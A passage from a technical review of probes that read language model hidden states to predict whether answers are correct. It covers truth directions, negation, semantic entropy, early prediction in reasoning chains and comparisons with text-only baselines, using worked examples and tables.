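CCS has a more basic weakness than its accuracy, which is that any feature present in one version of a pair and absent from the other can satisfy its loss. If the prompt mentions that a professor thinks the answer is yes, for example, only one version agrees with the professor, so CCS could learn that agreement instead of correctness. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes more generally that the most prominent feature left after CCS removes the difference between "Yes" and "No" need not be knowledge. A builder with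 even a few hundred labels has little reason to use CCS. It is mainly of interest for questions whose answers nobody can check, but what it has found is also hardest to determine for those questions.

### Why the word "not" breaks a truth probe

In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann challenged the idea that these classifiers detect truth. According to *Truth is Universal* (2024), they showed that Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, which was trained only on affirmative statements, failed on negated ones. A classifier that detects truth should also recognise true negated statements, such as "Paris is not in Japan".

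A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The second is 2 if the two places in the sentence belong together, as Paris and France do, and −2 if they don't. In affirmative statements, the two numbers always have the same sign. The mean for true affirmative statements minus the mean for false ones is (2,4). With all four statements below included, the difference is (2,0).

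| Statement | Hidden state | Score, affirmative training only | Score, training on all four |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1,2) | 10 | 2 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | (−1,−2) | −10 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | (1,−2) | −6 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1,2) | 6 | −2 |

The probe trained on affirmative statements mostly measures whether the places belong together, and it gets every negated statement wrong. Its AUROC is 1 on affirmative statements and 0 on negated ones. Its training data could not have revealed this problem. A non-linear classifier has the same problem, because it needs negated examples to learn that "not" reverses the answer.

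### Marks and Tegmark's difference in means

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested this with simple statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, and with negated or opposite versions. They used the LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and mostly read the hidden state at the full stop, where information about the whole sentence seems to collect.

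Training on statements together with their opposites improved transfer. Adding negated city statements to the ordinary ones helped mainly on negated statements about Spanish words, as expected from the toy example. Transfer was also better in larger models. In the two larger models, every kind of probe trained on number comparisons, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", was over 95% accurate on Spanish translations, which a probe could hardly achieve by learning only about numbers.

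Marks and Tegmark also checked whether the probes were just detecting likely text. For ordinary city statements, truth correlated strongly (0.85) with the probability the 70-billion-parameter model assigned to the text. For negated statements the correlation was −0.63, since the model assigns a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in", which makes the statement false. They then trained a probe to separate likely from unlikely text that stated no facts. This probe could tell true statements from false ones on some datasets, but it did worse than guessing on those where true statements tended to be unlikely. The truth probes must therefore use something beyond likelihood.

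In the two larger models, the difference in means classified about as well as logistic regression and CCS. It differed more from them in its effect on the model's output. The researchers added each direction to the hidden states and measured how far the model's verdict on Spanish translations moved from "false" to "true", where 0 is no effect and 1 is a complete switch. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference-in-means direction from city statements scored 0.77, compared with 0.13 for logistic regression. In the 70-billion-parameter model, they scored 0.58 and 0.55. The difference-in-means direction from likely text scored 0.70 in the 13-billion-parameter model, although it classified truth poorly. A large effect on the output is therefore not enough to show that a direction represents truth.

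Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements, and they acknowledge that their directions might represent "commonly believed" or "verifiable" instead of "true". This matters most for popular misconceptions, where a correctness probe could give a high score to an answer that repeats a false belief.

### A second direction for negation

*Truth is Universal* answers the negation objection by separating two directions. One distinguishes true from false statements in general, and the other is polarity-sensitive, meaning that it reverses when a statement is negated. We can write a hidden state, after subtracting the overall average, as roughly

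h = t·g + t·s·q

Here t is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and s is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction is g, and the polarity-sensitive direction is q. In the toy example, g is (1,0) and q is (0,2).

A probe fitted to affirmative statements finds a direction proportional to g + q, while one fitted to negated statements finds g − q. If g and q are at right angles, the dot product of g + q and g − q is ‖g‖² − ‖q‖². The two probes therefore point in nearly opposite directions when q is much longer than g, at right angles when q and g are equally long, and in nearly the same direction when g is much longer.

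This matches what Marks and Tegmark had seen in the 13-billion-parameter model. The directions separating true from false were opposite for city statements and their negations in early layers, at right angles somewhat later, and the same in later layers. The failure on negated statements is therefore compatible with the model having a general truth direction. The original classifier could not separate that direction from the polarity-sensitive one using its training data.

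The builder should include both affirmative and negated statements in the training data, so that q averages out. The 2024 result repaired the probe's treatment of "not", but didn't make it robust to rewording in general. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reran Azaria and Mitchell's classifier and other probes on altered versions of the statements, using the original versions to choose the layer. It concludes that these representations of truthfulness depend on superficial resemblance, so they hold up less well as the wording becomes less familiar to the model.

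### Reading the exact answer tokens

Truth directions mostly come from statements that researchers wrote. Marks and Tegmark explicitly exclude answers to questions, and don't count "What country is Paris in? France" as a true or false statement. A probe for a chatbot has to judge the model's own replies, which contain errors that the model gave a fairly high probability and may put the answer in the middle of a long sentence.

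Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* that the signal about correctness is strongest at the exact answer tokens. The last token of a reply is therefore a poor default place to probe, because it may be a full stop after a remark on something else. To locate the answer, a builder can search the reply for a known answer or have another language model extract it. Searching doesn't work for wrong answers in deployment, because nobody has a list of them.

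The same researchers found that probes transferred poorly from one task to another, which suggests that no single direction marks wrong answers across all tasks. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found a similar limit when predicting correctness before the model answered. Their trivia directions worked for some factual questions but barely at all for GSM8K. Anyone using a correctness probe should therefore train it on answers to the kinds of questions users will ask. A truth direction fitted to statements about cities is a useful starting point for research, but there is little evidence that it reliably detects errors in chat replies.

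### Semantic entropy

Another way to judge an answer is to sample more answers and see how much they vary. Kadavath and colleagues estimated the entropy of a model's answers from 200 samples per question. Entropy is higher when the probability is spread over more answers. It tended to be lower for trivia questions the model got right. On coding problems, entropy predicted correctness less well as models grew, because larger models often wrote many different programs that all worked.

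Short answers have a milder version of this problem. "Jefferson" and "Thomas Jefferson" are different strings with the same meaning. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, deals with this by first grouping answers that mean the same thing. If group i contains a share pᵢ of the samples, the entropy is

−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Suppose a model answers the question about the third president ten times. It writes "Thomas Jefferson" four times, "Jefferson" three times, "President Jefferson" once and "James Monroe" twice. Treating these as four separate answers gives shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 and an entropy of 1.28. Grouping them by meaning gives shares of 0.8 for Jefferson and 0.2 for Monroe, so the semantic entropy is 0.50. Ten answers with ten different meanings would have a semantic entropy of 2.30.

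Semantic entropy can catch errors only when the model's answers vary between samples. If the model wrote "James Monroe" all ten times, semantic entropy would be 0 even though every answer is wrong. The models that Ye and colleagues tested on recent events often repeated the same wrong answer.

Computing semantic entropy is also slow, because the system has to generate perhaps ten answers to every question and compare their meanings. Kossen and colleagues (2024) proposed semantic entropy probes to avoid this. The builder computes semantic entropy for a set of training questions, uses a threshold to label each question high or low, and fits a linear probe to predict the label from a single hidden state. In deployment, the system needs only that hidden state to make the prediction.

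Training these probes doesn't require reference answers, so a builder can use any questions that resemble real traffic. That is a considerable advantage over a correctness probe, but the labels measure the model's inconsistency, not its errors. A perfect semantic entropy probe would indicate low uncertainty for the model that always answers "James Monroe". It still makes sense to grade a few hundred answers to test the probe and see how many confident errors it misses.

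### Comparing knowledge inside and outside the model

A model that writes a wrong answer may still have enough information to recognise the right one. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measures this by scoring many candidate answers to the same question. External scores use the model's output probabilities, for example through P(True), while internal scores come from a probe on its hidden states. For each question, the paper pairs correct answers with incorrect ones and calculates the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher.

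For example, two correct and two incorrect candidates make four pairs. If the external score ranks two pairs correctly and the internal score ranks three, the model's external knowledge of the question is 0.50 and its internal knowledge is 0.75. Each value is the AUROC within a single question, so a score can't do well just by being higher on easy questions. Gekhman and colleagues found that the internal score generally ranked more pairs correctly than the external score.

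The comparison is fairer than most, but only the probe was trained on labelled answers. Some of the gap between the two scores could therefore come from what the probe learned from the labels about right and wrong answers, rather than from where in the model each score is read. The same is true of any probe that beats P(True). Fitting a similar classifier to the text of the answers would show how much of the gap the labels explain.

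### Tracing knowledge back to the training data

Ye and colleagues later added the training data to this comparison. Their LUMOS study uses the OLMo 2 models (7, 13 and 32 billion parameters), whose training data is public. They wrote multiple-choice questions about material in that data and collected others about events after the models' release. For each question, they recorded the model's answers, its judgments of those answers and the scores of probes on its hidden states.

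The verdicts are a cruder version of P(True), since the model outputs only "correct" or "incorrect". Ye and colleagues report that the largest model judged its answers well on material it had seen in training, but that its accuracy was near chance on newer events. They infer that a model can check its own answers only on material covered by its training data.

However, raw accuracy depends heavily on how many of the answers were right. The table compares the largest model's verdicts with the better of two trivial rules, calling every answer correct or every answer incorrect. The last column assumes that the verdicts cover the same answers as the accuracy figures. "Filtered" sets contain only questions that all three models had always failed in an open format.

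| Questions | Answers that were correct | Accuracy of the model's verdicts | Best trivial rule |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Seen, academic | 83.0% | 83.8% | 83.0% |
| Seen, web | 80.2% | 79.7% | 80.2% |
| RealTime QA, filtered | 43.6% | 54.8% | 56.4% |
| Current events, filtered | 43.8% | 53.5% | 56.2% |
| RealTime QA, unfiltered | 41.8% | 66.9% | 58.2% |
| Current events, unfiltered | 60.5% | 64.3% | 60.5% |

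On the seen questions, the model's verdicts were hardly more accurate than calling every answer correct, while on the unfiltered new questions they beat that rule by 4 to 9 points. So the table gives no clear evidence that the model judged itself better on seen material. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't account for class balance. AUROCs based on P(True) would have settled this, because they don't depend on the share of correct answers.

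The smallest model shows the same problem in reverse. Its verdicts were 28.0% accurate on seen academic questions and 61.3% accurate on filtered RealTime QA. Calling every answer incorrect would have given 24.5% and 66.1%. Ye and colleagues call this model overconfident on new material, but these figures suggest instead that it rejects nearly every answer.

### Rare facts that the model fails to give

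The study's other main claim is that models encode rare facts that they fail to express. For names that appear only once in the training data, Ye and colleagues contrast 84% "separability" in the smallest model's hidden states with 54% accuracy in its answers. The 84% is the average score that a linear probe gave to correct answers, not an accuracy or an AUROC. A probe that gave 0.84 to every answer, right or wrong, would get the same result, so the difference between the two figures does not measure how much knowledge is hidden.

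The same paper has a better comparison. The researchers also trained Azaria and Mitchell's classifier and counted the option it scored highest, out of four, as its answer, so its accuracy is on the same scale as the model's. The table shows both accuracies in percent; guessing would give 25%.

| Questions about | Who chooses | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Frequent names | Model | 86.5 | 87.7 | 92.2 |
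| | Classifier | 90.8 | 91.3 | 93.0 |
| Names seen once | Model | 53.6 | 60.9 | 68.2 |
| | Classifier | 75.7 | 77.5 | 79.4 |
| Current events after release, unfiltered | Model | 47.5 | 52.6 | 60.5 |
| | Classifier | 67.1 | 74.8 | 75.0 |

For names seen once, the classifier's lead shrinks from 22 points in the smallest model to 11 in the largest. This fits the claim that small models have more trouble retrieving rare facts than larger ones do.

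The classifier's lead is about as large on current events, at 14 to 22 points, although the models can't have read about these events. Ye and colleagues note that some of the questions may be answerable from older knowledge, but the result also suggests that the classifier could have learned clues in the wording of the options. If right options tend to be longer or more specific, for instance, a classifier trained on labelled options can pick them without drawing on any hidden knowledge in the model.

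Random sampling probably also adds to the gap. The model's accuracy is an average over 11 answers, ten of them sampled at temperature 1, whereas the classifier always picks the option it scores highest. If a model chose the right option 60% of the time on every question, its average accuracy would be 60%, but its most frequent choice would always be right. Sampling could matter here because the smallest model's answers about names seen once were fairly inconsistent, with the most frequent option making up 74% of samples. Comparing the classifier with the model's most probable option would remove the effect.

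LUMOS improves on earlier work by checking what was in the training data, which reveals that the gap also appears for unseen events. Together, LUMOS and *Inside-Out* make it fairly likely that hidden states contain some knowledge that models fail to express, but LUMOS probably overestimates the size of the gap.

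## How early the signal appears in long answers and reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a probe could predict from the first few dozen tokens of this chain of thought that the answer will be wrong, a system could restart or switch to a stronger model without generating the rest.

### Depth and time

"Early" can refer to depth or to time. Depth is the number of layers a token has passed through when the probe reads its hidden state, and time is the number of tokens the model still has to write before it answers. A probe on layer 16 of 32 at the last prompt token is halfway through the model in depth, but it comes before any of the answer is written. Reading a middle layer instead of the last one saves at most part of the computation for one token, whereas a warning 300 tokens before the answer can save 300 passes through the whole model.

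Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B to predict which option the model would choose in multiple-choice questions. They varied both the layer and the token position they probed. Early layers did poorly, and whether middle or late layers did better depended on the dataset. With the layer fixed, predictions on CosmoQA, a reading comprehension dataset, were close to random in the first quarter of the question and improved sharply at the last few tokens.

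Jan Kirin's *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* studies depth in Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its 48 layers four times on each token. Kirin used probes to pick the best of several finished answers, where random choice succeeds 28% of the time. At layer 8, the probe was right 40% of the time on the first loop, 56% on the second and 63% on the third. A probe trained on the fourth loop worked almost as well on the first loop as a probe trained on that loop, so the first loop probably contains the same information in a weaker form. All four loops finish before the model writes its next token, so these results don't show how far ahead a probe can predict an error.

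### Why the outcome may still be open

After a model reads a short factual question, the hidden state at the last token already reflects most of what will determine its answer. The outcome of a multi-step problem is less settled at that point. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, and the model gets each one right with probability 0.95, independently of the others. Its chance of a correct answer is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and that is the best prediction a probe can make before the model starts. After five correct steps the chance rises to 77%, and after a mistake it falls to nearly zero unless the model corrects it. Even a perfect probe would therefore become more accurate as the solution progresses.

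With greedy decoding, the prompt determines the whole solution, with no randomness. But the model hasn't computed that solution yet, so a probe on one hidden state would have to predict the outcome of hundreds of later forward passes. The probe is more likely to succeed by detecting which problems tend to be hard for the model.

In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) sample several continuations of a partial solution and train a probe to predict the share that end correctly. This label allows for cases where the outcome is still open. The model first writes a question about its own partial solution, and the probe reads the hidden states before and after that question. The probe's Brier scores ranged from 0.157 for a model with 1.7 billion parameters to 0.121 for one with 14 billion. Low Brier scores mean little unless we know how often the solutions succeeded, as with P(IK) on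 GSM8K.

The first reasoning step may largely determine the outcome. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) compares the answer a model gives after only that step with its final answer. Whether the final answer was correct depended heavily on the earlier one, and the paper concludes that people overestimate these models' ability to correct themselves.

### Early warnings from the prompt

Ashok and May use a probe's prediction only when it is likely to be right. They use validation data to find the lowest threshold on the probe's highest class probability above which at least 90% of predictions are correct. When the probability is below the threshold, they discard the prediction and have the model write its answer.

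One study tested a probe on 27 text classification datasets where Llama 3.1 8B explains its reasoning before choosing a class. Using the probe's prediction in place of the explanation whenever the probe was confident reduced computation by 65% on average and lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 points on any dataset.

The probes could also predict whether the model would decline to answer, but they often made confident predictions for only a minority of questions, such as 44% of those from SelfAware and just over 15% from KnownUnknown, another dataset that mixes answerable and unanswerable questions. More than 90% of these predictions were correct. Predictions of whether the model would fail to produce a required JSON format were less reliable, with accuracy as low as 84%, so the 90% target met on the validation data does not necessarily hold for new questions.

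Ashok and May report that longer outputs are harder to predict, but the correlation between output length and the probe's accuracy was only −0.061. Length therefore explains very little of the variation between questions.

In one study, probes trained to predict whether a multiple-choice answer would be wrong had close to random accuracy. The researchers suggest that a probe can't detect an error when doing so requires knowledge the model lacks. This explanation seems too broad, because Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues predicted wrong answers to factual questions fairly well from the same position. Lucky guesses may partly explain the low accuracy.

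### Predicting whether a chain of thought will succeed

In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) probed Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on three sets of maths problems: multiple-choice algebra (AQuA), olympiad problems and Chinese school exams. They used Azaria and Mitchell's non-linear classifier, not a linear probe. For each model and dataset, they trained it on 10,000 solutions and tested it on 1,000, half of them correct.

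The table shows accuracy in percent at different points in the solution, and guessing would give 50%. The baseline is BERT, a text classifier given only the words.

| Model and dataset | BERT, before start | Probe, before start | Probe, 10% | Probe, 50% | Probe, 90% | Probe, finished |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama, AQuA | 53.5 | 60.0 | 51.5 | 60.1 | 65.7 | 69.4 |
| Llama, olympiad | 69.1 | 76.4 | 75.1 | 76.5 | 73.8 | 75.9 |
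| Llama, school | 66.2 | 69.1 | 67.7 | 67.2 | 68.9 | 70.9 |
| Mistral, AQuA | 60.1 | 64.7 | 54.4 | 65.1 | 67.4 | 80.2 |
| Mistral, olympiad | 68.8 | 71.8 | 71.7 | 74.2 | 75.5 | 75.9 |
| Mistral, school | 65.5 | 67.1 | 68.0 | 67.8 | 67.6 | 71.4 |

Before the model wrote anything, the probe beat BERT by 2 to 7 points. The smaller leads could be due to chance or to the choice of layer, since Afzal and colleagues compared layers by their accuracy on the test set.

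Giving the probe 90% of the solution changed its accuracy by between −2.6 and +5.7 points. The largest late jump, from 67.4% to 80.2% for Mistral on AQuA, came in the last tenth of the solution, where the answer usually appears. Mistral's wrong solutions often ended with a statement that none of the options matched, which a classifier can detect from the words alone.

A probe can predict that a model will succeed before the model has worked out the answer. Afzal and colleagues interrupted Llama halfway through its solutions to 100 olympiad problems and asked for its answer, which matched its eventual answer only 28% of the time. Yet the probe was as accurate before the solution began as it was halfway through. It had probably learned which problems Llama tends to solve.

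*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, by Joey David, shows how much problem difficulty can contribute to a probe's AUROC. David fitted linear probes to the first few tokens of solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset, half of them easy and half hard. After four tokens, the AUROC was 0.84 overall, but 0.77 on the easy problems and 0.72 on the hard ones. One of the models, Qwen3-8B, solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones. At those rates, predicting success from the easy or hard label alone would give an AUROC of 0.77.

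David attributes the probe's later decline in performance to selection rather than a fading signal, because solutions to easier problems finish sooner and drop out of the sample. Of 1,500 solutions, only 566 were unfinished at 512 tokens. Comparing time points fairly requires following the same problems throughout.

Both studies also stopped the models at 512 tokens. A solution that hits this limit may count as wrong because it is unfinished, and a probe could then score well by predicting length. Kirin found this problem in an early test on GSM8K. With a limit of 224 tokens, 60.6% of answers counted as correct, while with 448 tokens, 94.2% of gradable answers were correct. Studies that probe reasoning should report how many solutions hit the limit and exclude them from at least one analysis.

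### Intermediate answers in reasoning models

Reasoning models write long chains of thought in which they often reach an answer and then try again. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split these texts wherever a word such as "wait" or "alternatively" marked a new attempt. They used another model to extract the answer from each part and grade it. They then trained a small network to predict the grade from the last layer's hidden state at the end of each part. When they searched over settings for this network, they often ended up with a purely linear probe.

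For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH and 0.67 on logic puzzles. Its probabilities were also well calibrated on MATH. Stopping as soon as the probe gave an answer a probability above 0.9 of being correct used 19% fewer tokens on MATH and left accuracy unchanged at 88.6%. A threshold of 0.85 used 24% fewer tokens and lowered accuracy to 88.2%.

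These probes evaluate answers the model has already stated. To test for an earlier signal, Zhang and colleagues also probed the hidden states at the ends of earlier paragraphs within each part. Accuracy was 65% a tenth of the way through the part, 69% halfway through and 74% at the 95% mark, and it peaked at 79% near the answer. Most of the improvement came at the very beginning and the very end.

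However, the early probes were less accurate than calling every MATH answer correct, which would be right about 77% of the time. The researchers had weighted the training data to balance correct and incorrect answers, which lowers accuracy on unbalanced data. The rise in AUROC over the same stretch is therefore better evidence of a signal.

Even that signal may come from answers the model has already given. It averaged almost seven answers per MATH problem, so most of the "upcoming" answers followed an earlier one. A probe could predict whether an upcoming answer is right by detecting that the earlier one was, if the model often repeats its answers. Testing only the text before the first answer would rule this out.

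In *Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Multi-Step Reasoning by Probing Internal States*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues score individual reasoning steps rather than whole answers, so that a system can choose which step to continue from. Their probe is a small transformer that can combine information from many tokens, so its results are weaker evidence of what a single hidden state contains.

### Forty-eight tokens into the reasoning

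Kirin ran the most careful test of prediction before the model states an answer. The main task uses generated logic puzzles. Each puzzle gives facts and rules, and the model has to decide whether a statement is true, false or unknown.

An earlier version of the test used all the text before the line marked "final answer", but in one set of puzzles, 56% of the gradable answers had already stated the correct conclusion by then. Kirin therefore used only the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and excluded answers that had already stated a conclusion. Of the cut-offs tested, this was the longest at which at least 75% of the training answers had not yet stated a conclusion, and Kirin chose it without using the labels. The probe averages the hidden states over both the prompt and the reasoning tokens, so it also has access to the question.

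Kirin ran the test on two sets of puzzles. The second contains only puzzles with longer proofs, and its labels use the first final answer the model gives instead of the last, so the figures in the two columns below are not directly comparable.

| AUROC of predictor | First set, 599 puzzles | Second set, 1,164 puzzles |
|---|---:|---:|
| Token log-probabilities | 0.515 | 0.530 |
| Word-count classifier | 0.641 | – |
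| Fine-tuned text classifier (DeBERTa) | 0.770 | 0.701 |
| Log-probabilities and question features | – | 0.681 |
| Hidden states | 0.758 | 0.683 |
| Hidden states, log-probabilities and question features | – | 0.734 |

On the first set, the probe on the hidden states did far better than the log-probabilities, which measure how much probability the model gave the tokens it wrote. It also beat a classifier based on counts of words and short character sequences. With the original labels, the fine-tuned text classifier did about as well as the probe. When Kirin relabelled the answers by the first final answer, the text classifier's AUROC fell to 0.523, while the probe's was 0.777.

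The second set tests whether the probe was mainly detecting difficult puzzles. Kirin gave the baseline six facts about each puzzle, including the length of its proof and the number of rules. With these, the baseline's AUROC was 0.681, almost the same as the hidden states' 0.683. Combining the two gave 0.734, a gain of 0.053 over the baseline. The 95% interval for this gain (−0.006 to 0.109) includes zero, so the test doesn't establish that the hidden states add anything. Only 59 of the 735 test answers were wrong, which helps explain the wide interval.

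The baseline is somewhat stronger than any a real system could use, because one of its six facts is which option is correct. Kirin includes this fact because the hidden states also reveal it. The probe may still use information other than difficulty, even though the AUROCs are similar, because two predictors can do equally well using partly different information. The higher combined score would be consistent with this.

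### Comparing two answers to the same question

To hold difficulty fixed, Kirin compared a correct and an incorrect answer to the same puzzle. A predictor that uses only the question can't beat 50% on this comparison, as with the within-question scores in *Inside-Out*. In the second set, the probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs (95% interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the log-probabilities and question features. Later analyses gave 71% for all 237 such pairs in the second set and 68% for 209 pairs in the first.

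The probe must therefore detect something besides difficulty. Both answers in a pair start from the same prompt, so their hidden states can differ only because the model sampled different words. A classifier given only those words might do just as well. In the second set, the word-count classifier matched the probe, scoring the correct answer higher in 75% of the 73 pairs.

Much of the signal seems to reflect which answer reaches its conclusion first. In 78% of the second set's 237 pairs, the incorrect answer did. The probe scored the correct answer higher in 76% of these pairs, but in only 52% of the pairs where the correct answer concluded first. It may therefore mostly detect reasoning that is about to end too soon. However, the correct answer concluded first in only 52 pairs, which is too few to rule out a modest signal unrelated to timing.

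These conclusions nearly always came after the 48 tokens given to the probe, so the probe must have used some sign that the model would finish early. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) makes this more plausible by showing that linear probes can estimate from a hidden state how far a model has got through its reasoning, though less well for long texts.

An early sign of haste could still help a system decide which attempts to abandon, but it loses its value if the system can wait for them to finish. Once all four sampled answers to a puzzle were finished, adding the early probe did not improve the error predictions of a baseline that used the answers' agreement, length and token probabilities, along with the question features.

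The result may also be specific to this model and task. In another version of Ouro, the probe scored the correct answer higher in 57% of 102 pairs. On GSM8K, it did so in 53% of 253 pairs. Both intervals included 50%. Correct and incorrect GSM8K answers reached their conclusions at similar times, so a probe that mainly detects early conclusions should fail there.

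## Comparing a probe with predictors that never see the hidden states

Some questions look harder than others, and a probe can score well just by picking up on that. Kazei asked Qwen3-1.7B 296 questions about facts from before its training data ended. It correctly answered 77% of the questions about history, 62% about culture, 29% about science and 27% about cinema. Someone who predicted "right" for history and culture and "wrong" for science and cinema would be correct 71% of the time without looking inside the model, compared with 53% for always predicting "wrong".

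*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) divides the information in a hidden state into question-side information, such as the question's topic and difficulty, and model-side information, such as whether this particular model has the knowledge it needs. A probe can use both, and its accuracy doesn't show how much each contributes. A text-only baseline has only the question, so the probe's lead over it estimates what the model-side information adds. The estimate is too high if the baseline misses something about the question that the hidden state captures.

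### What each comparison shows

The table lists the usual comparisons, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Comparison | What the predictor uses | What a probe's lead over it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Majority class | The most common label | The probe does better than a constant guess |
| Shuffled or control labels | The same hidden states with random labels | The score doesn't come from overfitting or memorised items |
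| Word counts | The words in the question | The probe uses more than vocabulary |
| Question features | Length, year, topic or expected difficulty | The probe uses more than these features |
| External text encoder | A vector that a separate model computes from the text | The hidden state has something the encoder lacks, or has it in a more usable form |
| Answer length and format | Visible properties of the finished answer | The probe detects more than obviously bad answers |
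| Output probabilities or logit margin | The model's own output scores | Access to the hidden states helps beyond access to the outputs |

The order is only rough, because the best baseline depends on the task. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) tested how well classifiers could decide how a piece of diagnostic evidence bears on a causal question. A classifier on Qwen2.5's hidden states had a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) of 0.659. Word counts reached 0.368, but the pretrained text encoders RoBERTa and GTE reached only 0.319 and 0.184. With GTE as the only baseline, the hidden states' lead would have been 0.475 instead of 0.291.

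The strongest text encoder to compare with a probe is probably another language model of similar ability. In the experiments described earlier, Kadavath and colleagues and Ji and colleagues predicted one model's errors using another model, and performance fell by less than 4 points. Any capable model could therefore get most of the information their predictors used from the question itself.

### Shuffled and control labels

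When Kazei reran the comparison with shuffled labels, choosing the layer again, the probe's lead over word counts averaged 0.6 points, and about 5% of the leads exceeded 1.3 points. A one-point lead over a text baseline is therefore no evidence that the probe has found information specific to the model.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a related test for probes that label individual words, for instance with their part of speech. Such a probe might simply memorise that "walk" is a verb, an example from *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), without using any grammatical information in the hidden state. Hewitt and Liang therefore give every word in the vocabulary a random label and train the same kind of probe on those labels. They define

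selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than multi-layer networks with similar accuracy, which is another reason to prefer them.

Low selectivity doesn't always mean a probe is bad. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe was 94.3% accurate on real part-of-speech labels and 74.5% accurate on random ones. This gap made it the least selective probe in the study, although another test had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that hidden states contain no information about random labels. A hidden state usually reveals which word it belongs to, and the word determines the random label.

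Random labels for individual questions make little sense for correctness probes, because each question normally appears only once and the training data would not help predict its label. Assigning random labels to groups of questions works better. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses groups in this way. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a chain of thought will recover the correct answer when the researchers patch it into another run. States from earlier in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position.

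One of the paper's controls shuffles the true labels among states at the same position. This preserves the success rate at each position but removes every other pattern. The real probes' AUROC beat the control's by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, so the probes must detect more than position. The same method would suit Kazei's questions, which come from templates. Shuffling the correctness labels within each template would show how well a probe can do just by recognising the template.

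Ordinary label shuffling does not rule out that a probe is only detecting question difficulty. If long questions are harder, a probe that measures only length will easily beat the shuffled-label baseline.

### How ConfabQA separates recent from unknown

Many tests of what a model knows mix easy questions about older facts with questions about events after the model's training data ended. Nearly all the correct answers are then to questions about older facts, so a probe can predict correctness by detecting a recent year. Kazei built ConfabQA, the set of 784 questions used in earlier sections, to avoid this.

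Qwen3-1.7B correctly answered 62.2% of ConfabQA's 143 questions about well-known older facts, 33.3% of its 153 about obscure older facts and 19.5% of its 488 about recent facts. The obscure questions are an important addition because their answers were probably in the training data, yet the model answered most of them incorrectly. For example, it named Jean-Pierre Jeunet as the director of *Three Colours: Blue*, a film by Krzysztof Kieślowski. Within the older questions, a probe can no longer predict errors from the date alone.

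Kazei compares each probe with four text baselines. The simplest uses counts of single words and pairs of words, with less weight on common ones. Another uses numerical features such as the question's length, any year it mentions and the number of capitalised words. The third adds the question's topic, and the fourth also adds its category (well known, obscure or recent). The category gives that baseline an advantage, because it includes a human judgement of difficulty that the text doesn't state.

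The table shows accuracy in percent for Qwen3-1.7B. The last two rows cover only questions that the model refused or got wrong.

| Prediction | Questions | Majority class | Word counts | Best text baseline | Probe | Probe's lead |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct, all questions | 784 | 70.0 | 76.7 | 80.0 | 82.4 | +2.4 |
| Correct, older questions | 296 | 52.7 | 79.7 | 81.8 | 84.8 | +3.0 |
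| Correct, obscure questions | 153 | 66.7 | 75.2 | 83.0 | 80.5 | −2.5 |
| Refused or wrong, all | 549 | 73.2 | 82.0 | 82.0 | 89.4 | +7.4 |
| Refused or wrong, recent | 393 | 62.6 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 87.0 | +9.6 |

On the older questions, the probe beats a baseline that always predicts the majority class by 32 points, but it beats the best text baseline by only 3. A paper that reported only the first comparison could have presented the same probe as strong evidence of self-knowledge.

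The correctness leads are also too small to distinguish from zero with this many questions. If two predictors answer the same n questions, and exactly one of them is right on a share d of those, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is roughly

√(d / n)

When d = 15%, the 95% interval is about ±2.7 points for 784 questions, ±4.4 for 296 and ±6 for 153. Kazei also finds that all three leads are within the variation between cross-validation folds.

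In a further test, Kazei drew 30 random subsamples with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. On all questions, the lead averaged 4.3 points and was positive in every subsample, but it averaged only about 1 point on the older questions and on the obscure ones. The hidden states may therefore add a little for Qwen3-1.7B, but there is no good evidence that they help with the obscure facts ConfabQA was meant to test.

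ConfabQA's reference answers also need more checking. An automated audit covered the 400 recent questions that Kazei had not verified. It flagged 22 for wrong answers or false premises and 43 as ambiguous. According to the dataset's dates, 107 of the recent questions concern facts from before the stated cutoff. A cleaner dataset might widen or narrow leads of 2 or 3 points.

### Larger leads for Llama

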